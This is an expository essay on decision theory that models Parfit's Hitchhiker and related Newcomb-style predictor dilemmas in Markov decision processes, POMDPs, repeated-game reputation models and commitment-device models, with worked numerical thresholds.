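# Representing Parfit's Hitchhiker and other predictor dilemmas in sequential decision models

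## The dilemma and the models used to represent it

Parfit's Hitchhiker is a thought experiment in decision theory. A driver finds a hitchhiker stranded in a desert and will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him when they arrive. Once she is in town, paying would cost her money and gain her nothing. But if she would refuse to pay for that reason, and the driver can tell, he will leave her in the desert.

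Parfit's Hitchhiker is one of several predictor dilemmas, in which someone acts on a forecast of what the agent will do. Such cases fit badly into the standard mathematical models of choice over time, where what happens next depends on the agent's current situation and action but not on what she would do later. Theorists have tried several repairs: treating the driver as a faulty sensor, giving the hitchhiker a way to bind herself, letting what happens next depend on more than the current situation and action, and modelling the driver's prediction with a copy of the hitchhiker or of her reasoning. These may not all describe the same dilemma, and comparing them requires a fixed story and a fixed set of numbers.

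### Parfit's desert and the later retellings

Derek Parfit published the original version of the dilemma in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and told it in the first person. His car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and the only other driver nearby is a stranger. Parfit promises the stranger a great reward for rescuing him, but he can pay it only once they reach his home. He is transparent, meaning that he cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", Parfit's phrase for a person who never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Paying at home would be worse for him, so he knows that he will break the promise. The stranger can tell that he will break it, and drives off.

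Parfit used the case in an argument about self-interest. On the theory he was examining, each person has one supremely rational aim, that his own life go as well as possible. The case shows that a purely self-interested person can do badly by that standard without miscalculating. Parfit did not think this refuted the theory, since a stranded egoist who accepts it has every reason to become trustworthy if he can. He also considered the objection that the traveller could simply decide, while still in the desert, to keep his promise. He replied that the decision follows from the traveller's existing character, because a man who knows he is never self-denying knows that he will not pay, and nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do.

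Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retold the hitchhiker story in a 2009 post, *Timeless Decision Theory*, with a driver as selfish as the hitchhiker. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading fleeting facial expressions, and he wants $100 from a cash machine in town. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, Yudkowsky raised the sum to $1,000 and had the driver ask whether the hitchhiker can honestly say that she will pay. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) made death in the desert equivalent to losing $1,000,000 and had the driver detect lies with 99% accuracy.

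Parfit's traveller gives himself away to anyone who looks, but the later hitchhiker faces an expert at reading people, whose error rate a theorist can vary. The later version also makes the stakes lopsided, with a life weighed against a modest sum. Parfit asked which disposition it would be better to have, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares ask what the hitchhiker should do in the city, after she has already had the ride.

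A lie detector is not quite a predictor, because it registers whether the hitchhiker now believes what she says about the future. The driver therefore relies on her knowing what she will do, and someone who sincerely expects to pay but later changes her mind would pass. Yudkowsky partly addresses this by letting the driver ask further questions, such as whether she has really thought through what she will do. Yudkowsky and Soares assume agents clever enough to know how they will act in town. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) omits the face-reading and models the driver as a predictor with some probability of anticipating payment.

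### When paying is the better plan

Let V be the value of being rescued and c the payment the driver asks for in town, with V = 1,000,000 and c = 1,000 unless stated otherwise. Staying in the desert has value zero. Let p be the probability that the driver rescues a hitchhiker who would pay, and q the probability that he rescues one who would refuse. Ex ante judgements are made from the desert, before the driver decides, and ex post judgements from town, after the rescue.

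Ex post there is little to work out. Paying leaves the hitchhiker with V − c = 999,000 and refusing leaves her with 1,000,000. Ex ante, the chance of getting to town comes in. A payer expects p(V − c) and a refuser expects qV, so the payer does better when

p(V − c) > qV.

The same condition can also be written as (p − q)V > pc. The extra chance of rescue times the value of rescue must exceed the payment times the chance of having to make it. If the driver cannot tell the two kinds of hitchhiker apart, p equals q and the refuser's expected payoff is higher by pc.

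Suppose the driver judges payers and refusers equally well, getting each right with probability a. Then p = a and q = 1 − a, and the condition becomes a(V − c) > (1 − a)V. Collecting terms gives a(2V − c) > V, or

a > V/(2V − c) = 1,000,000/1,999,000 ≈ 0.50025.

The dilemma arises even when the driver predicts only slightly better than chance. At 99% accuracy, a hitchhiker who pays has an expected payoff of 989,010, compared with 10,000 for one who refuses. At 51%, the figures are 509,490 and 490,000. Yudkowsky makes the same point informally, saying that a driver who is only fairly good at reading faces poses the problem as long as the hitchhiker values the change in her chances of rescue at more than $1,000.

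Assuming that the driver predicts payers and refusers equally well simplifies the model, but paying can do better without that assumption. Suppose a credulous driver rescues 99% of payers and 95% of refusers. He is wrong about nearly every refuser, yet payers still do better ex ante, with an expected value of 989,010 compared with 950,000 for refusers. With these stakes, paying does better whenever q, the probability that a refuser is rescued, is less than 0.999 times p, the probability that a payer is rescued.

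### Newcomb's problem, with the box closed and open

Parfit's Hitchhiker is related to an older dilemma, Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. As Neal (2026) describes it in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, a predictor examines a participant and forecasts whether she will take one box or two. He puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if he expects her to take only that box, and leaves it empty if he expects her to take both. A transparent box holds $1,000 in either case. She begins deliberating only after he has prepared the boxes, and she can take as long as she likes. The predictor is part of the physical world and does not see the future, and her deliberation cannot change what the opaque box contains.

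People who take only the opaque box usually find it full, yet taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. If the predictor is right with probability R, one-boxers average 1,000,000R and two-boxers average 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R), so one-boxers do better once R exceeds 0.5005. The hitchhiker's threshold is lower, at about 0.50025, because the one-boxer always gives up $1,000, while a hitchhiker who would pay does so only if the driver rescues her, which happens about half the time near the threshold.

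Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor's accuracy were 0.6. Neal disagrees, and notes that several later writers accept an accuracy of 90%. Neal also requires that nothing the participant knows about herself should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy in her own case. This is harder to satisfy at 90% than at 99.99%, because she may suspect that she is among the 10% for whom the method fails. Parfit's Hitchhiker needs a similar condition. The p and q in the inequality must be the rates for this particular hitchhiker, taking into account any ability to hide intentions, and an average over everyone the driver has ever met may be a poor estimate of them.

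In the version of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees what they contain before she chooses. The predictor puts $1 million in the large box if and only if he predicts that she will leave the $1,000 behind when she sees both boxes full. Yudkowsky and Soares call leaving the $1,000 "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker, and the payoffs support this.

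| Forecast and choice | Hitchhiker | Transparent Newcomb |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable forecast, agent gives up 1,000 | Reaches town and pays: 999,000 | Sees a full box, leaves the $1,000: 1,000,000 |
| Favourable forecast, agent keeps 1,000 | Reaches town and refuses: 1,000,000 | Sees a full box, takes both: 1,001,000 |
| Unfavourable forecast | Stays in the desert: 0 | Sees an empty box, takes the $1,000: 1,000 |

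Every Newcomb payoff is the corresponding hitchhiker payoff plus 1,000, and adding a constant to all outcomes does not change any choice. In both problems, a forecast comes first, then a result that the agent can see, and then a choice that can no longer affect the result.

The match depends on what the predictor forecasts. *Timeless Decision Theory* describes a stricter puzzle by Drescher, in which the large box holds the million only if the predictor expects the agent to one-box whether the box looks full or empty. Parfit's Hitchhiker has no counterpart to the empty-box choice, because a hitchhiker left in the desert has nothing further to decide. Neal regards transparent versions as not entirely coherent. A contrary agent who takes both boxes when she sees the million, and one box when she does not, would falsify any forecast of what she actually does. Forecasting only what the agent would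 do on seeing a full box avoids this problem. Parfit's Hitchhiker already has this restriction, because the driver cares only whether the hitchhiker would pay in town.

### What the decision theories recommend

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) defines the two traditional theories by the expected utility that the agent maximizes. Under evidential decision theory, she picks the act a with the highest E(U | A = a), her expected utility given the news that she does a. Under causal decision theory, she picks the act with the highest E(U(a)), her expected utility if an outside intervention set her act to a and left alone everything the act does not cause. Updateless decision theory goes back to Wei Dai's August 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which frames a decision as choosing the output that one's own algorithm gives for a particular input. An updateless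 agent ranks whole policies by their value before any observation, then does what the best policy prescribes for whatever she observes.

In Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, evidential decision theory recommends taking one box and causal decision theory recommends taking both, but in Parfit's Hitchhiker both theories recommend refusing to pay. A causal agent who has reached town refuses because nothing she does now can put her back in the desert. An evidential agent refuses because she already knows she is in town, so paying would give her no further evidence of having been rescued. Both agents know beforehand that they will refuse, and the driver nearly always leaves them in the desert. An updateless agent pays because paying on arrival was the best policy when judged in advance, and she does not revise that policy after seeing the town. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and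 Soares propose, also recommends paying, because the driver's judgement and the payment both depend on the same decision procedure.

The evidential agent changes her decision only because of what she has seen. She would one-box with the box closed because her choice is then evidence about its contents. Once she can look inside, or see that she is in town, her choice is no longer evidence of anything she doesn't already know. Any model of the hitchhiker must therefore specify what the agent knows at each step, which the standard sequential models do well.

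### Markov decision processes and hidden states

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a single agent acting step by step in a world that changes partly by chance. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition kernel, a reward function, a discount on later rewards and a starting distribution over states. The transition kernel T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation the agent can distinguish.

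A simplified example shows how the parts of the model work. It leaves out the driver's ability to judge the hitchhiker for now, and assumes that some drivers are kind and carry anyone, while the rest are hard and carry nobody. The states are the desert with a kind driver approaching, the desert with a hard driver approaching, town, a distant well, and death. In the desert, the hitchhiker can flag down the car or walk to the well, which she reaches alive with probability 0.3. Flagging down a kind driver always gets her to town, but if she flags down a hard one, she runs out of time and dies. In town, she can pay or refuse. Reaching town or the well gives a reward of 1,000,000, and paying gives a reward of −1,000. The example has only two steps, so it needs no discount.

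Backward induction solves such a problem by starting with the last decision. In town, refusing beats paying by 1,000, so the hitchhiker refuses, and getting to town is worth the full 1,000,000. In the desert, flagging a kind driver is therefore worth 1,000,000 and walking 300,000, so she flags. Flagging a hard driver is worth nothing, so she walks. In reinforcement learning the same procedure is called dynamic programming. Garrido-Merchán explains that it works because the maximisation separates across states. The hitchhiker can choose well in town without considering how she got there, and to choose well in the desert she needs to know only what town is worth.

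In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent cannot see the state and receives imperfect signals of it. The definition adds a set of observations and an observation kernel Z, which gives the probability of each observation o for the new state s′ and the action a that led there. Since the agent cannot base her policy on a state she does not see, she bases it on her history of actions and observations. A belief, which is a probability for each hidden state, condenses that history, and Bayes' rule keeps it current:

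new belief in s′ ∝ Z(o | s′, a) × Σ over s of [T(s′ | s, a) × old belief in s].

Suppose the hitchhiker cannot tell kind drivers from hard ones at a distance. Half of them are kind. Kind drivers slow down 80% of the time when they see her, and hard ones 20%. Nothing else has changed yet, so the sum reduces to her starting belief of 0.5. If the car slows, her belief that the driver is kind rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, flagging is worth 800,000, and she flags. If it does not slow, the belief drops to 0.2, flagging is worth 200,000, and she walks. This policy has an expected value of 550,000, compared with 500,000 for flagging every car. A classical theorem that Garrido-Merchán sets out shows that a POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are the beliefs, so beliefs can replace histories without loss. Backward induction therefore applies again, and she still refuses to pay in town.

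That refusal does not lower her chance of a ride in the model, whereas in Parfit's story it does. Let x be the probability that the hitchhiker's policy pays in town. Transition probabilities depend on the state and the action, not on the policy, so x cannot affect them. A hitchhiker with x = 1 and another with x = 0 who flag the same driver are taking the same action in the same state, and the model must give them the same chance of a ride. So p = q, and the refuser's expected payoff is higher by pc. Hiding the driver's character did not change this, because uncertainty about the driver does not make him respond to x.

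In the real dilemma, the choice in town changes the odds of getting there, so the separation across states that backward induction relies on no longer holds. Garrido-Merchán finds a similar failure in games, where one agent's reward depends on what the others do. A modeller can still include in the state any fact about the hitchhiker that already holds in the desert, give the hitchhiker more actions to take there, or abandon the standard definition and let transitions depend on the policy. Within the standard definition, however, the modeller cannot make the payment an input to the driver's decision, because the payment has not happened yet.

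### Four tests for a representation

A model can make paying the best choice just by including a large enough fine for refusing, so it should pass four tests to count as a representation of this dilemma.

1. The driver decides first. If the hitchhiker handed over the money before he made up his mind, the payment would buy the ride in the ordinary way, and a causal decision theorist would pay without a qualm.

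2. His decision varies with what the agent will do in town. If it does not, p equals q and there is no reason to be a payer. A good track record is weaker evidence of this than it looks. Neal discusses a fictional oracle who asks one contestant only whether she studies philosophy, and who forecasts accordingly. A driver with that method could be right about most philosophy students and would still leave behind the one who was going to pay.

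3. The agent can still refuse there. A hitchhiker who gave the driver her bank card and its code in the desert has no decision left to make in town. The question that Yudkowsky and Soares put to her, whether to go to the cash machine and pay, no longer arises.

4. Refusing is then worth more. If a court would make her pay with costs, or if her conscience would trouble her by more than $1,000, she pays because paying is better for her on the spot, and the ex ante and ex post judgements agree. Yudkowsky shuts out both possibilities: his driver does not want the bother of small claims court, and he asks readers who would pay out of honesty to imagine themselves as ideally selfish.

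The small POMDP with kind and hard drivers meets the first requirement because the driver chooses before the hitchhiker makes her choice in town. It also leaves her free to refuse to pay, and better off if she refuses. The only requirement it fails is the link between the rescue and the payment.

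## An ordinary POMDP with a noisy sensor on the agent's disposition

A real driver cannot see the future, so he must judge the hitchhiker by what he can observe when he pulls over, such as a face, a voice or perhaps a familiar name. Because the basis for his judgement exists before the rescue, a POMDP can include it in the state without letting a later payment influence an earlier rescue. The plain model includes a disposition, meaning a standing fact about the hitchhiker that correlates with paying, and gives the driver an imperfect reading of it.

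The standard way to include a fact like the agent's disposition is to make it a hidden parameter that is drawn at random at the start, stays fixed, and is never observed by the agent. Garrido-Merchán calls a model with such a parameter a latent Markov decision process. Game theorists treat a player's unknown character the same way and call it her type.

The driver would not need to be an exceptionally accurate predictor. Neal thinks it almost certain that a predictor in Newcomb's problem could use ordinary biographical data and crude brain measurements to do substantially better than the 0.5005 accuracy needed to favor one-boxing. This requires only that the tendency to take one box vary between kinds of people about as much as other habits do, though nobody has run the trial.

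### Solving the disposition model

The hitchhiker has a payer's disposition with prior probability m and a refuser's with probability 1 − m. Chance determines her disposition before the story begins, and her later actions don't change it. She receives reward V if she reaches town.

| State | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Desert, payer's disposition | Hail the car | Town with probability p, otherwise left behind |
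| Desert, refuser's disposition | Hail the car | Town with probability q, otherwise left behind |
| Town, either disposition | Pay | Reward of −c, end |
| Town, either disposition | Refuse | Reward of 0, end |
| Left behind | None | Reward of 0, end |

The driver's errors appear in the transition kernel T rather than the observation kernel Z, because Z carries signals to the agent and this sensor belongs to the driver. The hitchhiker observes whether she has reached town, which gives her evidence about her own disposition. If m = 0.5, p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, then on arrival she should assign probability 0.495/(0.495 + 0.005) = 0.99 to having a payer's disposition.

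Backward induction starts in town. Paying gives −1,000 and refusing gives 0, whatever her disposition, so she refuses no matter what she believes about herself. A policy that pays with probability x has the expected value

[mp + (1 − m)q] × (V − xc).

The bracket is her chance of rescue, and x does not appear in it. Raising x from 0 to 1 therefore lowers the value of getting to town without making rescue more likely. With the figures above, always refusing is worth 500,000 and always paying is worth 499,500. Even if the driver reads dispositions perfectly, so that p = 1 and q = 0, the chance of rescue is m and refusing is still worth mc more than paying.

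The flaw is easiest to see for a hitchhiker who knows that she has a payer's disposition. In the model, refusing is worth 990,000 to her and paying is worth 989,010. Yet a refuser who faces a driver with 99% accuracy should expect only 10,000. The 990,000 comes from cases in which the driver correctly classifies her as a payer and she then doesn't pay. When m = 0.5 and the hitchhiker follows the optimal policy, this sequence has a probability of 49.5% in the model.

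p and q were the rescue rates for someone who would pay and someone who would refuse, but the model attaches them to a label that does not affect what the hitchhiker does. The driver therefore rescues future payers and future refusers at the same rate, mp + (1 − m)q. The model passes three of the tests: the driver decides first, she can still refuse in town, and refusing is worth more to her there. It fails the second test because the driver's decision does not vary with what she will do.

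A modeller could put the policy itself into the state, since a hitchhiker who plans to refuse already has that plan when the car stops. The driver could then read x directly. But the hitchhiker still chooses in town whether to pay, and nothing in the definition of a POMDP makes that choice match the recorded plan, so the plan is just one more label. Removing refusal from a payer's options would force the match but fail the third test, and making payers enjoy paying would fail the fourth. Letting the hitchhiker choose her disposition in the desert gives her a commitment device, and letting m depend on x abandons the standard definition.

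### Whether refusing is the right answer

Causal decision theorists can accept this result as correct. When Neal writes out their calculation for Newcomb's problem, the probability that the opaque box is full is the same for both choices, so it cancels when their values are compared, however accurate the predictor is. The hitchhiker's chance of rescue cancels in the same way.

On this view, payers do better because the driver gives rides to people who will later pay even though they gain nothing by it. He rewards irrationality, and a rational hitchhiker who is left behind has been unlucky. If he took only tall passengers, nobody would say that the short people he left to die had decided badly.

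Neal defends the contestant whose oracle asked only whether she studied philosophy. In the original story, Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) have her take both boxes and find the opaque one empty, and Neal suspects they meant to mock her. But she knew how philosophy students choose, so she could work out beforehand that the opaque box was empty. Taking both boxes got her $1,000, whereas taking only the opaque one would have got her nothing.

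The comparison with height is open to challenge. A hitchhiker's decision cannot change her height, but if she had thought the matter through and decided to pay, the driver might have seen a different expression on her face. The causal theorist's reply is strongest when the driver reads something that the hitchhiker's reasoning cannot affect. This is true of every driver in the disposition model, because the hitchhiker's disposition is fixed before she chooses anything. The model's solution therefore cannot settle what she should do when the driver responds to her reasoning itself.

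### What the driver might be reading

The hitchhiker's expression is probably the driver's best evidence of her plan, because it reflects what she now expects to do and she has little control over it. It can't reveal a later change of mind, but the driver can reduce his other errors by taking more than one reading. Garrido-Merchán considers a sensor that is right 85% of the time. Starting from even odds, one reading makes the disposition it indicates 85% likely, and a second that agrees makes it 97% likely. This assumes that the errors are independent, which seems optimistic because a skilled liar who fools the driver once may fool him again in the same way.

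Neal's predictor predicts a person's choice from the groups they belong to. It might sort people by whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. This gives sixteen categories, and in the simplest version the predictor assumes that each person will do what most people in their category do. The attributes need not cause the choice. Height, for example, may be informative only because it correlates with sex.

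Finding out what people in each category do is harder, because people often answer hypothetical questions differently from how they act. Neal's predictor avoids this problem by staging fake trials first, perhaps with bribed witnesses to vouch for its accuracy. A driver could remember which passengers had paid, but he would never learn what the people he left behind would have done.

Past conduct can also be informative. Neal discusses a 1992 experiment in which Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky asked forty people several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas, then gave them a Newcomb problem with about a dollar at stake. They told the participants that a program had predicted this last choice from the earlier answers, and 65% took one box. The program did not exist, but the experimenters later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices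 of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers.

Neal thinks these figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, because the experimenters chose the rule using the same forty people they tested it on. A driver that accurate would rescue 70% of payers and 29% of refusers, so the expected payoff would be 699,300 for payers and 290,000 for refusers.

### Accuracy across a population and accuracy for one traveller

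A gap like that between the rescue rates of payers and refusers does not show that any individual could improve her chances by paying. One of Neal's numerical examples illustrates this if we replace one-boxers with payers. Suppose 80% of travellers belong to a group in which only 5% pay, and the other 20% to a group in which 55% pay. The driver can tell the groups apart but knows nothing else. He rescues everyone in the small group and nobody in the large one.

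Payers make up 15% of all travellers, and 11 of those 15 percentage points come from the small group, so the driver rescues 73.3% of payers. He also rescues 10.6% of refusers. Averaged over the population, payers expect 732,600 and refusers 105,882. But the driver rescues everyone in the small group and no one in the large group, so p equals q within each group. Resolving to pay therefore costs a traveller in the small group $1,000 without changing her chance of rescue, and makes no difference to the outcome for a traveller in the large group.

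Neal makes the same point with a predictor that is equally accurate about both kinds of people. With these groups, its accuracy can be at most 77.0%, which it reaches by forecasting favourably for everyone in the small group and a random 13.9% of the large one. Someone who knows this rate and knows that she belongs to the large group should put her chance of a favourable forecast at 13.9%, whatever she chooses. She learns nothing more about her own case from the 77%, which describes the predictor's record.

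Her choice is informative only if she lacks some of this knowledge. Neal shows that a participant who has no idea which group she is in should use the population accuracy as her own. If she finds that she takes one box, that is evidence that she belongs to the group that usually takes one box. Such ignorance is hard to imagine if the groups depend on age or height, but plausible if they depend on brain volume or gene variants.

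Neal also calculates how accurate a participant should think the predictor is in her own case if she knows her group but has no idea how its members choose. For a predictor with 70% accuracy and two groups of equal size, the figure is still 70%. If the groups contain 80% and 20% of the population, it is about 72% for someone in the larger group and 63% for someone in the smaller. Facts that only she knows can lower it further, in one calculation to 56% for a participant with a private characteristic that a fifth of people share.

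These figures all exceed the 50.025% at which payers start to do better, so an evidential reasoner who had not yet learned the forecast would treat them as a reason to pay. They do not change the POMDP's solution, because a POMDP agent revises her belief about the hidden state when she observes something, and choosing to pay is not an observation. If she reaches town 99% sure that she has a payer's disposition, she is still 99% sure after refusing.

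Neal's calculation treats the participant's choice as evidence about her group but assumes that the forecast and the choice are independent within each group. The disposition model likewise assumes that rescue and payment are independent given the agent's disposition. Both can reproduce a predictor's high accuracy even though no one can get rescued by choosing to pay.

### When the record follows the traveller

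If the hitchhiker expects to need another ride, she can influence what her past conduct will be by then. Suppose she is stranded repeatedly, and drivers rescue her as long as she has never refused to pay. The state now includes her record, which is clean until her first refusal and permanently spoiled afterwards. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight she gives to the next encounter relative to this one.

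In town, refusing saves c and makes everything afterwards worth zero. Paying costs c and keeps the record clean, so at the next encounter she gets a ride worth at least V. Paying is therefore optimal whenever δV ≥ c, or

δ ≥ c/V = 0.001.

If she always pays, a clean record is worth (V − c)/(1 − δ) at the start of an encounter. She should therefore pay if δ(V − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ c, which simplifies to the same condition, δ ≥ c/V.

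The condition matches a well-known result about the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Under grim trigger, a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Garrido-Merchán shows that cooperation lasts between two such players if the discount factor is at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R from mutual cooperation and P from mutual defection. In his example these payoffs are 5, 3 and 1, so the threshold is one half. For the hitchhiker, T is V, R is V − c and P is zero, so the threshold is c/V, which is 1/1000 because a ride is worth a thousand times its price.

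Forgiving drivers need slightly more patience from her. If they leave her behind once after a refusal and then treat her record as clean, and if she survives being left, paying is optimal when δ ≥ c/(V − c), about 0.001001. Drivers who sometimes misread the record also raise the threshold. Suppose they rescue her with probability p when her record is clean and q when it is spoiled, and she lives to be stranded again after every failure. Refusing once then costs her (p − q)V − pc at each later encounter, and paying is optimal when

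δ ≥ c/[(p − q)V + (1 − p)c].

At 99% accuracy this is about 0.00102. If drivers ignore the record, p equals q and no discount factor below one is high enough.

Paying can be optimal in an ordinary sequential model here because the payment comes before the rides it affects. Garrido-Merchán uses tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's previous move, to make the general point that the best response to an opponent who follows a fixed rule is the solution to an ordinary Markov decision process. The hitchhiker's record affects later rides just as a player's previous move affects tit-for-tat's next move, so value iteration finds the policy of paying without modeling prediction.

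But a record that makes her pay also removes the difficulty of the one-off case, because refusing in town is no longer worth more once she counts the rides she would lose. The repeated version therefore fails the fourth test. Neal rules out the same motive in Newcomb's problem by requiring that the participant care only about the money from a single episode, which probably means that nobody may take part twice.

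### Planning for an observer's belief

A record that is either clean or spoiled is a crude summary of what drivers might think of her. In *A unifying framework for observer-aware planning and its complexity*, Miura and Zilberstein (2021) model an observer's opinion directly. They argue that an interactive POMDP can represent planning around an observer in its most general form, but that such models are complex and hard to solve. Their simpler alternative, the observer-aware Markov decision process, has a set of possible types for the agent, a rule that turns her history of states and actions into the observer's belief about her type, and a reward that depends on that belief.

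To form this belief, the observer usually assumes that an agent of each type chooses actions that are good by that type's standards more often than bad ones, then applies Bayes' rule to the agent's actions. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends the model to observers who see only part of what happens. In this extension, the agent sees everything, including what the observer sees, so she can track the observer's belief and plan around it.

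Suppose the driver first watches what the hitchhiker does with a borrowed fuel can. He thinks that payers return borrowed things 90% of the time and refusers 30%, and he starts from even odds that she is a payer. If she returns the can, his belief that she is a payer rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. If she keeps it, the belief falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.35) = 0.125. He takes passengers only when the belief is above 0.6. Keeping the can is worth $50 to her, which is less than the ride is worth, so if she plans around his belief, she returns the can to look like a payer, gets her ride and refuses to pay in town.

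In these models, the observer's belief affects rewards but not transitions. To make the driver act on his belief, a modeller can add it to the state and let the transition to town depend on it. The result is still an ordinary Markov decision process, because the belief depends only on what has already happened, but it is harder to solve than a standard POMDP. Lepers and colleagues note that the best achievable value can jump as the observer's belief changes, as it does when the driver's belief crosses a cut-off of 0.6. Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein (2024), in *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs*, find approximate solutions by dividing the range of possible beliefs into a grid.

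One version used by Lepers and colleagues comes closer to the driver's task. At each step, the observer guesses the agent's next action, and the agent loses reward if his best guess is wrong. A hitchhiker whom the driver expected to pay would then have a reason to pay in town if the penalty for surprising him exceeded $1,000. But this penalty on refusing is much like a bad conscience, and it fails the fourth test. The observer also bases his guess on the policy he assumes the agent follows, so the guess stays the same if the agent actually follows a different one.

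### A known last ride

Reputation gives the hitchhiker a reason to pay only while she expects to need more rides. Suppose she and the drivers know that she will need exactly ten. If the drivers go only by her record, she pays for the first nine, because each payment costs 1,000 and preserves at least one more ride, worth 1,000,000 before discounting. On the tenth, her clean record gets her the ride, and she then refuses to pay. At that point her record is no better a guide to whether she will pay than the payer's label in the disposition model.

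Drivers who also know that there are only ten occasions would leave her behind on the tenth, because they would expect her to refuse to pay. Paying on the ninth would then not get her another ride, so she would refuse then too, and they would leave her behind on the ninth. The same reasoning carries back to the first ride. Garrido-Merchán shows more generally that if a game has only one equilibrium and the players repeat it a known number of times, backward induction produces that equilibrium in every round. For the hitchhiker and a driver who reasons this way, the equilibrium is that she would refuse to pay and the driver leaves her behind.

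With these stakes, even slight uncertainty about the ending prevents the collapse. If δ is the chance that she will ever need another ride, she should pay whenever δ is at least one in a thousand. Parfit's traveller, however, meets a stranger only once and has no record and no later ride to lose.

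## Adding a commitment device to the POMDP

Before the driver decides, a hitchhiker with no later rides to lose could still bind herself to pay. She might sign a contract with a ruinous penalty for refusing, or leave the money with a friend who will hand it over on arrival. Economists and philosophers call this a commitment device. Andreou explains in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* that such devices change a person's options or incentives so that backing out becomes impossible or would leave the person much worse off.

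A commitment device fits easily into an ordinary POMDP because the hitchhiker commits before the driver decides. It also lets her change her odds of rescue, which she can't do when chance fixes her disposition.

### What the device is worth

The enlarged model's state also includes whether the hitchhiker has the device. The driver's sensor now detects the device, so p and q become his rescue rates for hitchhikers with and without it. The device costs k, and in this version it removes the hitchhiker's option to refuse to pay.

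| State | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Desert, before the car stops | Buy the device | Cost of k, desert with device |
| Desert, before the car stops | Do without | Desert without device |
| Desert with device | Hail the car | Town with device with probability p, otherwise left behind |
| Desert without device | Hail the car | Town without device with probability q, otherwise left behind |
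| Town with device | Pay | Reward of −c, end |
| Town without device | Pay | Reward of −c, end |
| Town without device | Refuse | Reward of 0, end |

As before, arriving in town brings a reward of V. Without the device she refuses to pay, so town is worth V to her. With it she has to pay, and town is worth V − c. Buying the device is therefore worth p(V − c) − k in the desert, and doing without is worth qV. She should buy whenever

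k < p(V − c) − qV.

Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, gives the hitchhiker a 90% chance of rescue if she would pay (p = 0.9) and a 10% chance if she would not (q = 0.1). Her expected payoff is then 899,100 with the device, before subtracting its price, and 100,000 without it. The device is therefore worth buying at any price below 799,100, even though she pays that price whether or not the driver rescues her. If she had to pay for the device only after reaching town, it would be worth buying for up to about 887,900.

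In this form the hitchhiker can observe everything that matters to her, so the model is a plain MDP. It becomes partially observable again if the driver relies on her disposition when he sees no device. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to have a payer's disposition or a refuser's. Her chance of rescue without the device is then 0.5, and her expected value without it is 500,000, since she will refuse to pay in town. The most she should pay for the device falls to 399,100. If she knew she had a payer's disposition, she should turn the device down even if it were free, because the driver would rescue her at the same rate without it and the device would only make her pay.

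These figures all assume that the driver's error rates are fixed. If he instead reasons strategically about the hitchhiker, even slight noise in what he sees may destroy the value of committing, according to a result by the economist Kyle Bagwell.

### Forbidding refusal and fining it

Many real commitment devices penalise an option instead of removing it. Suppose the hitchhiker is fined F if she refuses to pay the driver in town. She pays him if F is greater than c, which is 1,000. A fine of exactly 1,000 leaves her indifferent, so it works only if she settles the tie in the driver's favour. When the fine works, she never incurs it, so the device is worth exactly as much as one that removes the option to refuse.

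If enforcement is uncertain, the fine has to be larger. A penalty of 5,000 deters her only if she thinks the chance of enforcement is at least one in five. Removing her option not to pay avoids that calculation, but it requires someone or something that can make her pay.

Both versions make paying the best plan by changing what happens in town. If the device removes the option to refuse, she has no decision left to make there, and the model fails the third test. If it fines her more than c for refusing, she can still refuse but would lose money by doing so, and the model fails the fourth. Andreou describes a general worry that commitment looks redundant when a person prefers the option she has committed to, and irrational when she does not. A fine above c makes the commitment redundant by the time she reaches town, since she would then choose to pay anyway.

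Greene argues that decision theory should treat a binding act as just another available act. A traveller who has this act available faces a different decision problem from Parfit's. Parfit's case assumes that the traveller cannot commit himself irrevocably before the rescue and that the stranger cannot impose a penalty on him that matches the reward. Adding the device solves the hitchhiker's practical problem by dropping these assumptions.

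Some causal decision theorists think a commitment device is all the solution the problem needs. Greene reports a 2004 argument by Frank Arntzenius and his co-authors that rational people who do badly in such cases do so because they cannot bind themselves, not because they are irrational. Greene replies that a traveller charming enough to talk any driver into a ride would also escape the desert, yet nobody would conclude that the travellers who die there die from a lack of charm. The driver leaves them because of what they would do in town. That seems to describe the driver correctly, but it doesn't show that refusing to pay in town is irrational.

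### One choice, made in the desert

If the device costs nothing, the model can be reduced to a single decision. The hitchhiker chooses "pay" or "refuse" in the desert, the driver reads her choice with errors given by p and q, and she carries it out if she reaches town. Choosing "pay" has an expected value of 899,100, and choosing "refuse" has one of 100,000. Causal and evidential decision theorists would both choose "pay", because in this model the choice comes before the rescue and affects its probability.

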